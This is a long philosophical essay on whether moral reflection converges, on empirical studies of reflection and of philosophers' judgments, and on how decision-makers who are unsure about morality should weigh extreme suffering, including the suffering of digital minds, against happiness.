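One possible source of moral disagreement is a difference in knowledge. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. Others make reasoning errors that they would admit as soon as somebody pointed them out. Advanced AI could remove many such disagreements. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that each person could eventually run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years of thought. They also quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that human brains, even those of the greatest philosophers, may be bad at philosophy.

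An owner who thinks digital workers feel nothing and a campaigner who thinks they are in agony may have the same values, and a good theory of consciousness might end their dispute. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry out a programme, but seldom ask whether it is worth having. People may use AI advisers in the same way.

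Some philosophers expect reason to lead people to the same values. *Should we expect moral convergence?* quotes Michael Smith, who holds in *The Moral Problem* that claims about what people have reason to do are true only if fully rational creatures would end up with the same desires. Smith thinks we can have some confidence that they would. If he is right that these claims require convergence but wrong that it would happen, none of them is true, including the claim that people have reason not to torture.

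Derek Parfit also expected people to agree under ideal conditions. The article *Does Anything Matter?* describes his view that we can recognize a reason to avoid future agony, whether or not we care about it now, much as we can see that 1 + 1 = 2. On this view, we also have reasons, though not always decisive ones, to prevent other people's agony. In *On What Matters*, Parfit tried to show that the best versions of three rival traditions, including Kant's ethics and consequentialism, agree about which acts are wrong. According to a review of *On What Matters, Volume III*, he was deeply unsettled that philosophers he admired still disagreed with him about the nature of morality, and he worked to show that their disagreements hid an underlying agreement.

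Parfit had to work hard to reconcile the major moral theories, which is some evidence that people don't easily converge, at least on theory. His example of agony is more encouraging, because people who agree about little else may find it obvious that we have reason to avoid future agony.

Experience might also lead people to the same values. The early draft describes a view on which anyone who has certain experiences, such as bliss, can see that they are good. The case seems even stronger for pain, since people in agony don't need an argument to see that it is bad. The machine imagined earlier, which would let owners feel what their digital workers feel, might change many minds if the owners agreed to use it.

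Such a pull should work on aliens and AI systems as well as on humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both this broad convergence and almost no convergence at all are more plausible than the common belief that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI. In their view, shared human nature is not specific enough to lead people to a single best future. It may be specific enough for them to agree on which futures are worst.

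### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposed goal for a superintelligent machine, assumes only partial agreement. In the full formula, quoted by Moret, the machine predicts what humans would want if they "had grown up farther together" and acts where those wishes converge. It could therefore act on a shared wish to end torture without settling the questions on which people still disagree.

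Yudkowsky adds that the machine should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want, but people may want different methods. Moret also reports an argument that designers can't leave everything to the machine, because they have to decide whose views count, how to measure those views and how to combine them. A handful of sadists could stop the machine from preventing torture if the designers required unanimity, and a minority who cared about insects could be outvoted every time if the majority decided.

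### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

David Sobel thinks that what is valuable for a person depends on what that person would want under idealised conditions, but he denies that different people's idealised wants are likely to converge. On this view, reflection could improve everyone's values by their own standards and still leave people as divided as before.

As Guardo explains in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, the philosopher Sharon Street thinks a person has a reason to do something if the judgment that they have one survives scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgments about reasons. On this view, there could be an ideally coherent Caligula, a tyrant who has conclusive reasons to torture people for fun. He has made no mistake of fact or logic, so more information won't reform him. Followers of Kant such as Christine Korsgaard disagree,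 because they think certain moral judgments hold from every possible point of view. Street thinks people have similar reasons only because they happen to share a human nature.

Street also explains why people agree as much as they do. Natural selection favoured creatures whose judgments led them to act in ways that helped them reproduce. Realists could say that those judgments also tracked the moral truth, but Street considers this a worse scientific explanation than the simpler one that the judgments were useful. They could instead say that evolution had nothing to do with moral truth, but then our moral beliefs could be right only by luck. If Street is correct, nearly all humans objecting to agony is weak evidence of a moral truth that an AI system would also discover, though this agreement is still good news if humans are in control.

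Parfit argued that a coherent set of wants can still be irrational. He imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains except those on future Tuesdays, and who would choose an agonising operation on a Tuesday over a lesser pain on another day. Street defends a version of this man who becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, rather like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals.

The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies that a man with this ability doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays. A proper test would offer him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, after someone has tricked him into believing it is Wednesday so that his detachment never begins. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he does care about Tuesdays; otherwise, he seems as irrational as ever.

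Many people will share that intuition, but it is about a person's own pain, and Caligula may already care about his own. To change him, reflection would have to take him from "my agony is bad for me" to "your agony gives me a reason to stop", and Street denies that reason alone forces anyone to take that step. The example shows only that a Caligula is possible, not how often real fanatics would keep their aims after reflection.

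### The choice of procedure

Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) questions whether even one person has a single set of idealised preferences. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to build a world of tiny mirrored machines with patterns of light bouncing inside them. It can't explain why to the ordinary Carlsmith, but insists that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The being may have discovered something precious, or the process that created it may have given it values alien to Carlsmith's. If a person's true values are whatever the right process produces, nobody can check the result against an independent standard, so those values depend on which process is chosen.

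The same problem arises with less exotic methods of reflection. A novel could contain no falsehoods or bad logic and still reliably turn altruists into egoists. An altruist who read it during reflection would end up with different values from one who didn't. People could choose their method by consulting their present attitudes, but those attitudes conflict, and some people would choose methods that lock in their mistakes. They could ask which method they would choose after reflection, but they would already need to know which method to use for that reflection. A method also isn't justified just because the people it produces approve of it, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might see the brainwashing as enlightenment.

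Telling future decision-makers to reflect carefully is incomplete guidance, because their conclusions might depend on what they consider first. A council that began by studying digital workers in pain might adopt very different policies from one that began by studying the value of scientific knowledge, even if both were conscientious and eventually read the same books.

Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that reflection would lead many of his possible idealised selves to devote themselves to eating bricks, and he allows that they may agree on some values. Opposition to agony is a good candidate, though he accepts that a perfectly coherent being could want as much suffering as possible.

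### Agreeing on the worst without agreeing on the best

Avoiding the worst outcomes may require much less agreement than reaching the best ones. Chi (2024) observes in *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk* that people tend to disagree more about what is most valuable than about what is bad. Some think only happiness matters and others add justice or diversity, but almost everyone thinks suffering is bad. Focusing on preventing suffering might therefore be a reasonable way to combine their views.

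Preferences show a similar pattern. It seems bizarre to call it ideal to create lots of people who crave green cubes and then give them the cubes, but creating them and withholding the cubes seems plainly bad.

One commenter on Chi's post doubted that bad things are any simpler than good ones, since friendship and love have opposites in hostility and hate. Another replied that complicated evils may well exist, but that practically everyone accepts that extreme suffering can be extremely bad. There is no good thing that people agree on as widely. Many people would value a man's happiness less if it depended on a false belief that his partner loved him, but they would consider his torment nearly as bad if it depended on a false belief.

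In the earlier illustration, two people with an 80% chance of agreeing on each question agreed on all ten only 11% of the time. If preventing agony required them to agree on just three questions, such as whose suffering counts, what can outweigh it and whether anyone deserves it, they would agree on all three 51% of the time.

The first of these is enough to divide people who share a theory. *Should we expect moral convergence?* compares a utilitarianism that counts only biological humans with one that also counts digital minds. These views are very close compared with the full range of possible moral views, and followers of both would say that suffering is terrible, but only one group would object to a billion simulated animals in pain. Better science might show whether the animals feel anything, but it wouldn't make people care. Moret pointed out that factory farming adds to the worry,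 though most people who buy cheap meat have not reflected on it for long, so their behaviour is limited evidence of what they would want if they had.

People can also agree that agony is bad but disagree about how much good would justify it. The symmetric controllers described earlier believe that agony is bad, yet they would settle distant galaxies at once and accept some suffering in exchange.

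People might even disagree about which disasters are worst. According to *critical-level* utilitarianism, a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 and a civilisation creates a trillion faintly pleasant lives, each with a welfare of 1. A total utilitarian would score this as +1 trillion and a critical-level utilitarian as −4 trillion, although nobody suffers. A decision-maker with the critical-level view might therefore use resources to prevent this future instead of preventing agony.

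People who agree that "suffering is bad" may still disagree about whether anyone deserves to suffer. The phrase can mean that suffering is bad for the person who suffers, or that it makes the world worse. People who believe in retribution accept that pain is bad for the guilty, since it would otherwise be no punishment, but deny that their pain makes the world worse. Caligula, too, knew that torture was bad for his victims. Even if everyone in a poll agreed that agony is bad, the respondents could therefore include the people most likely to inflict it.

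So general agreement that extreme suffering is bad would not be enough. Controllers would also have to agree that it is bad whoever suffers it, that ordinary gains don't justify it and that nobody deserves it. This requires much less agreement than WAM-convergence, because they could still disagree about happiness, beauty and the nature of morality. For example, a Kantian and a utilitarian could support the same ban on tormenting digital minds for different reasons.

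Preventing the worst is more demanding in another way, because a few people who disagree can do enormous damage with a small share of the resources, as with threats. Either nearly everyone able to cause suffering on that scale would have to agree, or those who agreed would need the power to stop the others.

### Evidence that would help to settle it

The best evidence for convergence would come from people, or other minds, who started with very different values and reached the same conclusions without influencing one another. Past agreement between societies is weaker evidence if one of them conquered, traded with or converted the other. *Should we expect moral convergence?* also warns that civilisations might come to share values because those values make them rich or powerful, which would not be evidence that the values are right.

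Disagreement among experts is evidence against convergence. *Does Anything Matter?* mentions Immanuel Kant and Jeremy Bentham, who reached very different views about what we ought to do, though nobody could call either of them ignorant or confused. Still, each had only one human lifetime to think, and neither had a science of consciousness.

Following people as they reflect would be more informative, and some experiments have begun to do this. If reflection works like a random walk, people's differences should keep growing the longer they think, and the order in which they encounter the arguments should affect where they end up. If something is drawing them together, their differences should shrink or level off, and the order should matter less over time. The most useful studies of views on the worst suffering would examine how people respond to the suffering of animals, digital minds and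 hated criminals, and test whether those who say that agony is always bad would give up anything to prevent it.

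## What experiments and surveys show about moral reflection

Researchers can't observe a million years of moral reflection, but they have studied the effects of a minute's reflection, an hour's class and a career in philosophy. If people's moral views converge as they reflect, the order in which they encounter arguments should matter less to those who have reflected longest.

### A minute of thought and a career of training

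*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested this on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two versions of the trolley problem, a puzzle about killing one person to save five. In one version, somebody diverts a runaway boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other, somebody either pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path or pulls a lever that drops a person into its path.

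Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as the midpoint. Diverting the boxcar averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after the push or the drop, so the same act went from fairly good to slightly bad. Philosophers' ratings shifted about as much as everyone else's, although the study was large enough to detect even a small difference between the groups. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave both acts the same rating when the diversion came first and 56% when it came second. That comparison included only 99 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but there was no sign that expertise reduced the effect of order.

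The wording of a choice had an even larger effect. In one case, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme would save 200 for certain, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Both save 200 people on average. In this case and a similar one about a nuclear meltdown, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many would die, but 32% did when the options described how many would be saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

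Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These people took a median of 98 seconds over the first trolley case, twice as long as the rest. Thinking longer changed their answers. Only 39% rated the two trolley cases equally, compared with 54% of the others. But the extra thought didn't measurably reduce the effects of order or wording.

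Ninety seconds of reflection is weak evidence about the effects of long reflection. The comparison between philosophers and other academics is more informative because it covers years of training, which made no detectable difference. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, says later studies have confirmed the findings.

However, the options in these cases were closely matched. When two programmes save the same number of people on average, a small influence can decide the choice. It doesn't follow that a change of wording would lead philosophers to approve of torture. Their general principles seemed steadier than their verdicts on cases. Whichever case they had read first, about 60% endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. But in an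 earlier study by the same researchers, the order of the cases had shifted philosophers' support for that doctrine by 16 percentage points.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback, or a change in how people present choices, might work better than telling people to reflect. Feedback is hard to arrange in ethics, because a philosopher can't check a moral judgement the way a weather forecaster can check whether it rained. Presentation is easier to change. The council imagined earlier, whose policy on digital workers depended on what it studied first, could split into groups that studied the evidence in different orders. If the groups reached different conclusions, the council would at least know that the order might be affecting its judgement.

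### Whether ethicists behave better

Reflection can prevent suffering only if it also motivates people to act. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight matters, including eating meat, giving to charity, voting, donating blood and keeping in touch with their mothers. For some of these, the study compared the professors' answers with what they had actually done.

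Ethicists expressed somewhat stricter moral standards. But *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011), an earlier draft of the paper, reports that they did not behave significantly better than both comparison groups on any issue. Ethicists' conduct matched their views more closely than the other two groups' did on voting, but less closely on charitable giving. *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) presents such results as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has much power over what people believe and do.

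These professors were not randomly assigned to their fields. If people who find it hard to behave well are drawn to ethics, studying it might have improved them without making them better than their colleagues. Much of an ethicist's work also has little to do with emails or phone calls home.

Future decision-makers' personal conduct may matter less than their public decisions. A legislator who eats meat can still vote to ban cages, and a ban on cruelty to digital workers would depend more on votes than on personal sacrifice. The contrast between voting and charity is consistent with this possibility, but it is one pair of results from one survey.

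### An hour's class on eating meat

An experiment with students had more encouraging results. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each group read an article, could watch a related video and then met for a 50-minute discussion.

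Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied the ethics of eating meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity, according to UC Riverside (2020). Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, reporting on an early version of the results, says that in campus purchase records, meat fell from 52% to 45% of the meat group's meal-plan spending, with no evidence of a rebound in the two months of data.

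*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* reports a follow-up by the same researchers with 730 students in three classes. The students read an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels and discussed it in small groups, and half also watched a video with footage from factory farms. As in the earlier study, the students ate less meat afterward.

So reflection can change what people do, at least when it concerns a particular habit and suffering they can picture. The researchers had picked a favourable topic. They expected students' opinions about meat to vary widely and change easily, and they knew that most philosophers who write about it favour eating less factory-farmed meat. In the follow-up, the assigned reading argued for one side, so the class measured how well a good argument persuades people, which may differ from what they would conclude if left to reflect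 freely. Students may also have wanted to please their teachers or classmates, though it is harder to see why that would affect their lunch choices several weeks later.

The class changed students' views but left them more divided. Among students who hadn't studied meat, 29% agreed with the statement, so two picked at random would give different answers 41% of the time (2 × 0.29 × 0.71). Among those who had, 43% agreed, so two would differ 49% of the time. Any group that moves from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing has to pass through an even split, so the students who had studied meat may have been on the way to a new consensus. They may also have stopped there, and one survey after one class can't show which happened.

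A *deliberative poll* is better suited to the question. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and survey them again. Evidence of convergence would have to include how far apart the answers were before and after, because the average can move without the answers getting closer together.

Even a smaller spread could be misleading, because people who spend a weekend together may agree in order to get along. A stricter test would keep the groups apart and compare their answers. If 20 groups each agreed on a different answer, discussion would have produced agreement within each group without the groups converging. If the same AI system summarised the arguments or proposed compromises for every group, agreement between groups might owe more to the system than to the arguments.

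### How far philosophers agree

Philosophers have spent much longer than a weekend debating one another. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world. The table combines figures from PhilPapers' *Survey Results* and Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe*.

| Question | Most popular answer | Main rival, where reported |
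|---|---|---|
| Is abortion permissible? | Sometimes, 82% | |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No, 75% | |
| Do moral judgements express beliefs that can be true or false? | Yes (cognitivism), 69% | No (non-cognitivism), 21% |
| Is human genetic engineering permissible? | Sometimes, 64% | |
| Would you choose immortality? | Yes, 45% | No, 41% |
| Does moral belief motivate by its nature? | Yes (internalism), 41% | No (externalism), 39% |
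| What is consciousness? | Functionalism, 33% | |

Philosophers agree more about some practical questions than about the theory behind them, which supports the earlier suggestion that people can accept the same ban for different reasons. For example, three quarters of philosophers oppose capital punishment. This is only partly reassuring for anyone worried about retribution, since someone can oppose executions because courts make mistakes and still think the guilty deserve to suffer.

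The near tie on moral motivation matters because MacAskill and Moorhouse's dilemma for moral realists has one branch for each answer. Views on consciousness may matter even more for digital workers. Functionalists think a mental state is defined by the role it plays, which suggests that a computer could feel pain if it worked in the right way. Functionalism is the most popular view, but only a third of respondents support it. Philosophers who agreed completely about how bad pain is could still disagree about whether there was any in a factory run by software.

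There is little sign that philosophers are steadily approaching agreement. Compared with a similar survey in 2009, they had moved towards non-cognitivism, the minority view of moral judgement. They had also moved away from denying free will, a position that supports one of the main arguments that nobody deserves to suffer.

A decade is a short time in philosophy, and philosophers may exaggerate their disagreements because they build reputations by finding objections. They may also exaggerate agreement, since English-speaking academics have similar educations and often similar politics. Their shared opinion on abortion, for example, might owe as much to their surroundings as to argument. Agreement between philosophers from traditions that developed separately would be stronger evidence.

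### Who wants to revise their beliefs

Nearly all participants in these studies were academics or students in philosophy classes. Other people may not want to reflect at all. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that roughly one in five people in Western societies sees no need to base beliefs on evidence. It cites *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2020), which asked participants how far they agreed with eight statements about changing one's mind.

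In Pennycook and colleagues' first sample, of 375 Americans from an online work platform, 19% scored at or below the midpoint of the scale, which the researchers take as a sign of resistance to evidence. In a more representative American sample, 43% did so when the statements referred to "beliefs", but only 20% when they referred to "opinions". Some people probably took "beliefs" to mean their religion. The measured share who resist evidence therefore depends heavily on one word, and all three samples were American. People who say they would change their minds may also fail to do so in practice.

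Among both Democrats and Republicans, people who were more open to evidence also cared more about kindness, fairness and avoiding harm. This mildly supports the optimists, though a correlation can't show that openness made anyone kinder.

Pennycook and colleagues also tested whether open-mindedness pushes political opponents apart. Of ten political issues, capital punishment was the only one on which open-mindedness was significantly associated with opposite opinions in the two parties. More open-minded Democrats were more opposed to it, and more open-minded Republicans were more in favour. This exception is unfortunate because one worry about future decision-makers is that they might think wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

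Democrats who were more open-minded were much more likely to accept that humans are warming the climate, but open-mindedness made little difference among Republicans. The gap between the parties was therefore wider among open-minded people, even on a question of fact.

The fanaticism essay also cites the World Values Survey (2024), an international poll in which interviewers ask whether religion is always right when it conflicts with science. Of 2,596 Americans questioned in 2017, 31% agreed. CEDMO's *Science vs. religion* (2024) reports 18% for Czechia and 31% for Slovakia in 2022. In Iran, 51% agreed and 20% said they didn't know, according to World Values Survey (2023) data collected in 2020.

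The essay puts Pakistan above 90%, which fits World Values Survey (2021) data from 2012. On a scale from 1 to 4, where low numbers mean agreement, Pakistani answers averaged 1.34 with a standard deviation of 0.56. Those figures are possible only if at least 95% of those who answered agreed.

These numbers are weak evidence of how people would respond to a moral argument. Someone who thinks scripture outranks science may still care deeply about suffering, and religious communities often revise how they read their scriptures. The numbers are better evidence of whether people would consent to the process. The fanaticism essay argues that coherent extrapolated volition probably wouldn't reform a fanatic, who may wish to be more devout and unwavering and may see any change to God's word as heresy. It does suggest one approach that might work, which is to tell fanatics that if they are right, more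 knowledge can only vindicate them.

### Human limits or limits of reflection

Optimists can reply that these studies reveal the limits of human brains. People tire, forget the first case while reading the second and are swayed by the choice of words. A mind that could consider every version of a puzzle at once might have none of these weaknesses. With the billions of simulated reflections that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, anyone could vary the starting points and the order of the arguments, then check whether the results agreed. The gap between a philosophy professor and a chemist is tiny by comparison, so unsurprisingly it made no difference to the results.

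Sceptics can answer that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no detectable reduction in order effects from philosophical training, so there is no trend to suggest that far more training would nearly remove them. Optimists therefore have to assume that future minds will differ from ours in kind. Removing mistakes also needn't produce agreement. The best-trained people available still split almost evenly over moral motivation, and few of them would attribute that to tiredness or misleading wording.

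The meat classes are the most relevant to the worst suffering, because they concerned beings who can't argue for themselves. An article and an hour of discussion opened a gap of 14 percentage points. Future people will have far more than an hour, which is some reason for optimism, but the students who changed their minds so quickly were probably the easiest to persuade. More than half of those who took the class still did not agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, and nobody knows how many of them would be convinced by more classes.

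## How controllers unsure of morality would weigh extreme suffering

Careful controllers may still be undecided after all the reflection they have time for. Someone who knows every argument about whether happiness can outweigh agony might end up 70% confident that it can. Their next decision then depends on how they handle *moral uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which moral view is right, even when the facts are clear.

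Suppose a council has to choose between two plans for settling a group of star systems. Plan A is fast and productive. Plan B is slower, but inspectors check every digital worker for signs of pain. The council divides its confidence between two moral views. On the symmetric view, a unit of suffering counts as much as a unit of happiness. On the suffering-focused view, a unit of extreme suffering counts 200 times as much.

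| Plan | Happiness | Extreme suffering | Score on the symmetric view | Score on the suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10 | 990 | −1,000 |
| B | 300 | 0.1 | 299.9 | 280 |

### Following the likeliest view

The simplest rule is to act on whichever view seems most likely to be right. The council would then choose Plan A until its confidence in the suffering-focused view passed 50%.

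*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) rejects this rule, partly because its result depends on how people count views. Suppose the council is 60% confident in the symmetric view and 40% in the suffering-focused one, so it chooses Plan A. Then a member points out that the symmetric view comes in two versions, which differ slightly about what happiness is, and the council gives each 30%. The suffering-focused view is now the most likely, so the council has to switch to Plan B, although it has learned nothing about suffering. The council could avoid this by choosing the plan most likely to be right, counting every view that supports it, and would then go back to Plan A.

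Neither version of the rule accounts for how much is at stake. Rozendal gives the example of someone who is 51% confident in one theory and 49% confident in another. One option scores 100 on the first theory and −100 on the second, while another option scores 99 on both. Following the more likely theory means choosing the first option and accepting a 49% risk of doing something horrific to gain one point on that theory.

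### Averaging across the views

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. A driver who thinks a blind corner is probably clear should still slow down, because hitting someone would be far worse than arriving late. In the same way, people should multiply an option's score under each moral view by their confidence in that view, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total.

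If the council is 30% confident in the suffering-focused view, Plan A scores 0.7 × 990 − 0.3 × 1,000 = 393 and Plan B scores 294, so it chooses A. At 40%, A falls to 194 while B hardly changes, at 292. The council switches to B at about 35%. Averaging amounts to acting on a single compromise view that counts suffering between 1 and 200 times as much as happiness, and the council chooses B once that weight passes about 71.

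MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord support the comparison between moral and factual uncertainty by imagining a diner who is sure it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether a chicken is one. The diner can't tell whether this doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person. It would be odd if what the diner should eat depended on the answer. Owners of digital workers could easily be in the same position, unsure whether their doubts are about consciousness or about ethics.

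### Letting the views bargain

Nick Bostrom suggested another rule in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) ask the decision-maker to imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its likelihood. The delegates bargain and vote, and the decision-maker does what the parliament decides.

A majority could outvote everyone else, so Newberry and Ord have the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Believing in the lottery gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions, and choosing the option with the most votes prevents one that hardly anyone supports from winning by luck.

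Suppose 70 of the council's 100 imaginary delegates hold the symmetric view and 30 hold the suffering-focused one. If they can't agree, they expect a lottery with a 70% chance of Plan A and a 30% chance of Plan B. That lottery is worth 783 on the symmetric view and −616 on the suffering-focused view. Someone then proposes Plan C, with 800 units of happiness and 3 of extreme suffering, which is worth 797 on the symmetric view and 200 on the suffering-focused view. Both groups prefer Plan C to the lottery, so they adopt it. It produces less than a third as much extreme suffering as Plan A would.

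Averaging would also favour Plan C once somebody had thought of it, but the delegates have a reason to look for it. The two rules can disagree. If the best available compromise had 810 units of happiness and 7 of extreme suffering, both groups would still prefer it to the lottery, but its average score would be 385, slightly below Plan A's 393. Newberry and Ord think averaging tends to pick extreme options and often misses compromises that people would intuitively choose.

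If no compromise existed, Plan A would win by 70 votes to 30. The suffering-focused delegates would then need something to trade, such as their votes on decisions they care less about.

The agenda matters in a moral parliament, where delegates represent different moral views, because majority preferences can form a cycle. With three views and three plans, two thirds of the delegates might prefer the first plan to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. The parliament could then keep switching between plans, or make a series of choices that every delegate thinks worse than some other series. Settling every decision in one session would prevent this, but nobody could work out the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) also object in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that the parliamentary idea is too vague to show how the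 parliament would behave.

### Comparing units across views

The 35% threshold depends on the table's assumption that a unit of happiness is worth the same on both views, and that suffering is 200 times worse on the suffering-focused view. But someone could equally assume that a unit of suffering is equally bad on both views, and that happiness is worth 200 times less on the suffering-focused view. Plan A would then score 5 − 10 = −5 on that view, and Plan B would score 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4.

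The suffering-focused view still implies the same ranking of the plans and the same trade-offs, but the gap between its two scores has shrunk from 1,280 to 6.4. The gap on the symmetric view is still about 690, so the council would now choose Plan A unless it was more than about 99% confident in the suffering-focused view.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe the same problem with animals. Suppose someone believes human welfare counts 10,000 times as much as animal welfare, but thinks the two might count equally. If they do, animals might matter 10,000 times more than this person thought, or humans 10,000 times less. Eating a chicken risks a grave wrong in the first case but not in the second. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think that a person can reasonably believe either, and that choosing between them is largely a moral question.

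A council that couldn't choose between the two scales might split its confidence in the suffering-focused view equally between them. The threshold would then be about 52%.

A council might instead try to give every view an equal say by rescaling each view's scores to cover the same range. With only two plans to compare, this puts the threshold at 50%. But it has a strange consequence when someone starts to count more beings. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord imagine a utilitarian who begins to count animals and so finds that a world with 100 humans and 800 animals contains five times as much value as before. To keep the range the same, the utilitarian would have to conclude that each human matters only a fifth as much as before. A council that began to count digital minds would likewise have to give each human less weight.

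### When one view swamps the rest

Suppose the council's other view is that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. A council that follows the most likely view would ignore this one until it became the most likely, and would then choose Plan B. In the parliament, this view's delegates would argue hard for Plan B, but their share of the votes would still only match the view's likelihood.

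Averaging can give a very different result. If both views give happiness the same value, extreme suffering is infinitely bad on the new view, and even a one-in-a-billion chance that this view is right makes Plan B the better choice. If the council could also choose an empty universe, it would have to reject Plan B too, since B contains a little extreme suffering. A very unlikely view can decide the choice even if the weight it gives suffering is finite. If suffering counted a million times as much as happiness, the council would switch to Plan B once its confidence in the new view reached about 0.007%.

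MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call this the problem of *fanaticism*. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism and gives 1% to a view on which lying is absolutely wrong. Averaging across the two views seems to forbid the lie, which they find absurd. But Doug should also give some small chance to a view on which letting the ten people die is absolutely wrong. The calculation then has no answer, because both choices carry some chance of an infinite wrong. The council would face the same problem if it gave any chance to a view on which giving up so much happiness is infinitely wrong.

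Their main reply is that tiny chances of infinite outcomes cause the same problem when people are unsure about facts, so whatever solves it there will probably also solve it for moral uncertainty. They also suggest using only an absolutist view's ranking of the options, without putting a number on how wrong each one is.

The council could also avoid this problem by changing the scale. If it assumes that the views agree about how bad suffering is, happiness matters on the absolutist view only for breaking ties. Plan A then wins unless the council is about 99% confident that nothing can outweigh extreme suffering, whereas on the original scale almost any confidence in that view was enough to choose Plan B. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord admit that the original scale seems more natural to them, but they would have Doug give some weight to each. If the council did the same, the scale on which the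 views agree about suffering would determine its choice even if that scale received very little weight.

Swamping can also favour larger populations over better lives. *Moral Uncertainty* quotes an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, in which someone could raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion, but average happiness would halve. On one way of comparing the two theories' scales, someone unsure whether to maximise total or average happiness should choose the larger population unless they are more than 99.99999999% confident that the average is what matters.

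Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord generalised this point. Rozendal explains that value on the total view grows without limit as the population grows, while on many rival views it levels off, so in a big enough universe the total view dominates the average. But Rozendal points out that the stakes also grow without limit on views that give suffering extra weight. In the council's case, multiplying everything in both plans by a trillion would not change the 35% threshold.

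### What the two sides conclude

DiGiovanni draws on this point in the critique described earlier. He warns against assuming that a vast future favours the symmetric view, because the total view that dominates in large populations could just as well be a suffering-focused one. He thinks Arrhenius's impossibility proof justifies a lot of uncertainty between the two. In his view, this uncertainty should lead people who hold a symmetric view to take suffering more seriously, and he thinks that includes most people who work on the long-term future. People who act only on a suffering-focused view should move somewhat the other way. He doesn't conclude that extreme suffering must come first no matter how unlikely the suffering-focused views are.

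MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord say that relieving suffering matters more than promoting happiness on some reasonable views and equally on others, but they know of no reasonable view on which it matters less. They conclude that anyone unsure which view is right should give suffering at least a little extra weight.

In the essay *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse examine how much the choice of scale affects decisions about the long-term future. They compare a safe option, with a 90% chance of a pleasant but modest utopia, to a risky one, with a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future. They divide their confidence equally between three views: that value has no limits, that both good and bad have limits, and that only good does.

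If extinction scores 0 and the best future scores 1 on all three views, the safe option scores about 0.53 and the risky one about −333. Nearly all of the −333 comes from the view that sets no limit on how bad a future can be, under which the worst future scores −10,000. If the views are given equal weight based on how widely their scores vary, the two options score about the same, with the safe one slightly ahead. If MacAskill and Moorhouse instead match the views in pairs, the risky option looks far better. Matching in pairs assumes that views with no limit on how bad a future can be treat suffering as equally bad, the same assumption that raised the council's threshold to 99%.

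They call such comparisons "very thorny" and draw only tentative conclusions. When every option is better than extinction, views without an upper limit on value should probably have the most influence. Plausible methods also disagree about which option is best, with some responding to extremes of both good and bad and others mostly to extremes of bad. Conscientious controllers could therefore accept or refuse a one-in-ten chance of the worst feasible future depending on which method they use.

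### How much suffering caution would prevent

MacAskill estimates that an uncertain person should give suffering about 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness. Even at 10 times, Plan A scores 900 and Plan B scores 299, so a council with these weights would choose Plan A despite its extra suffering.

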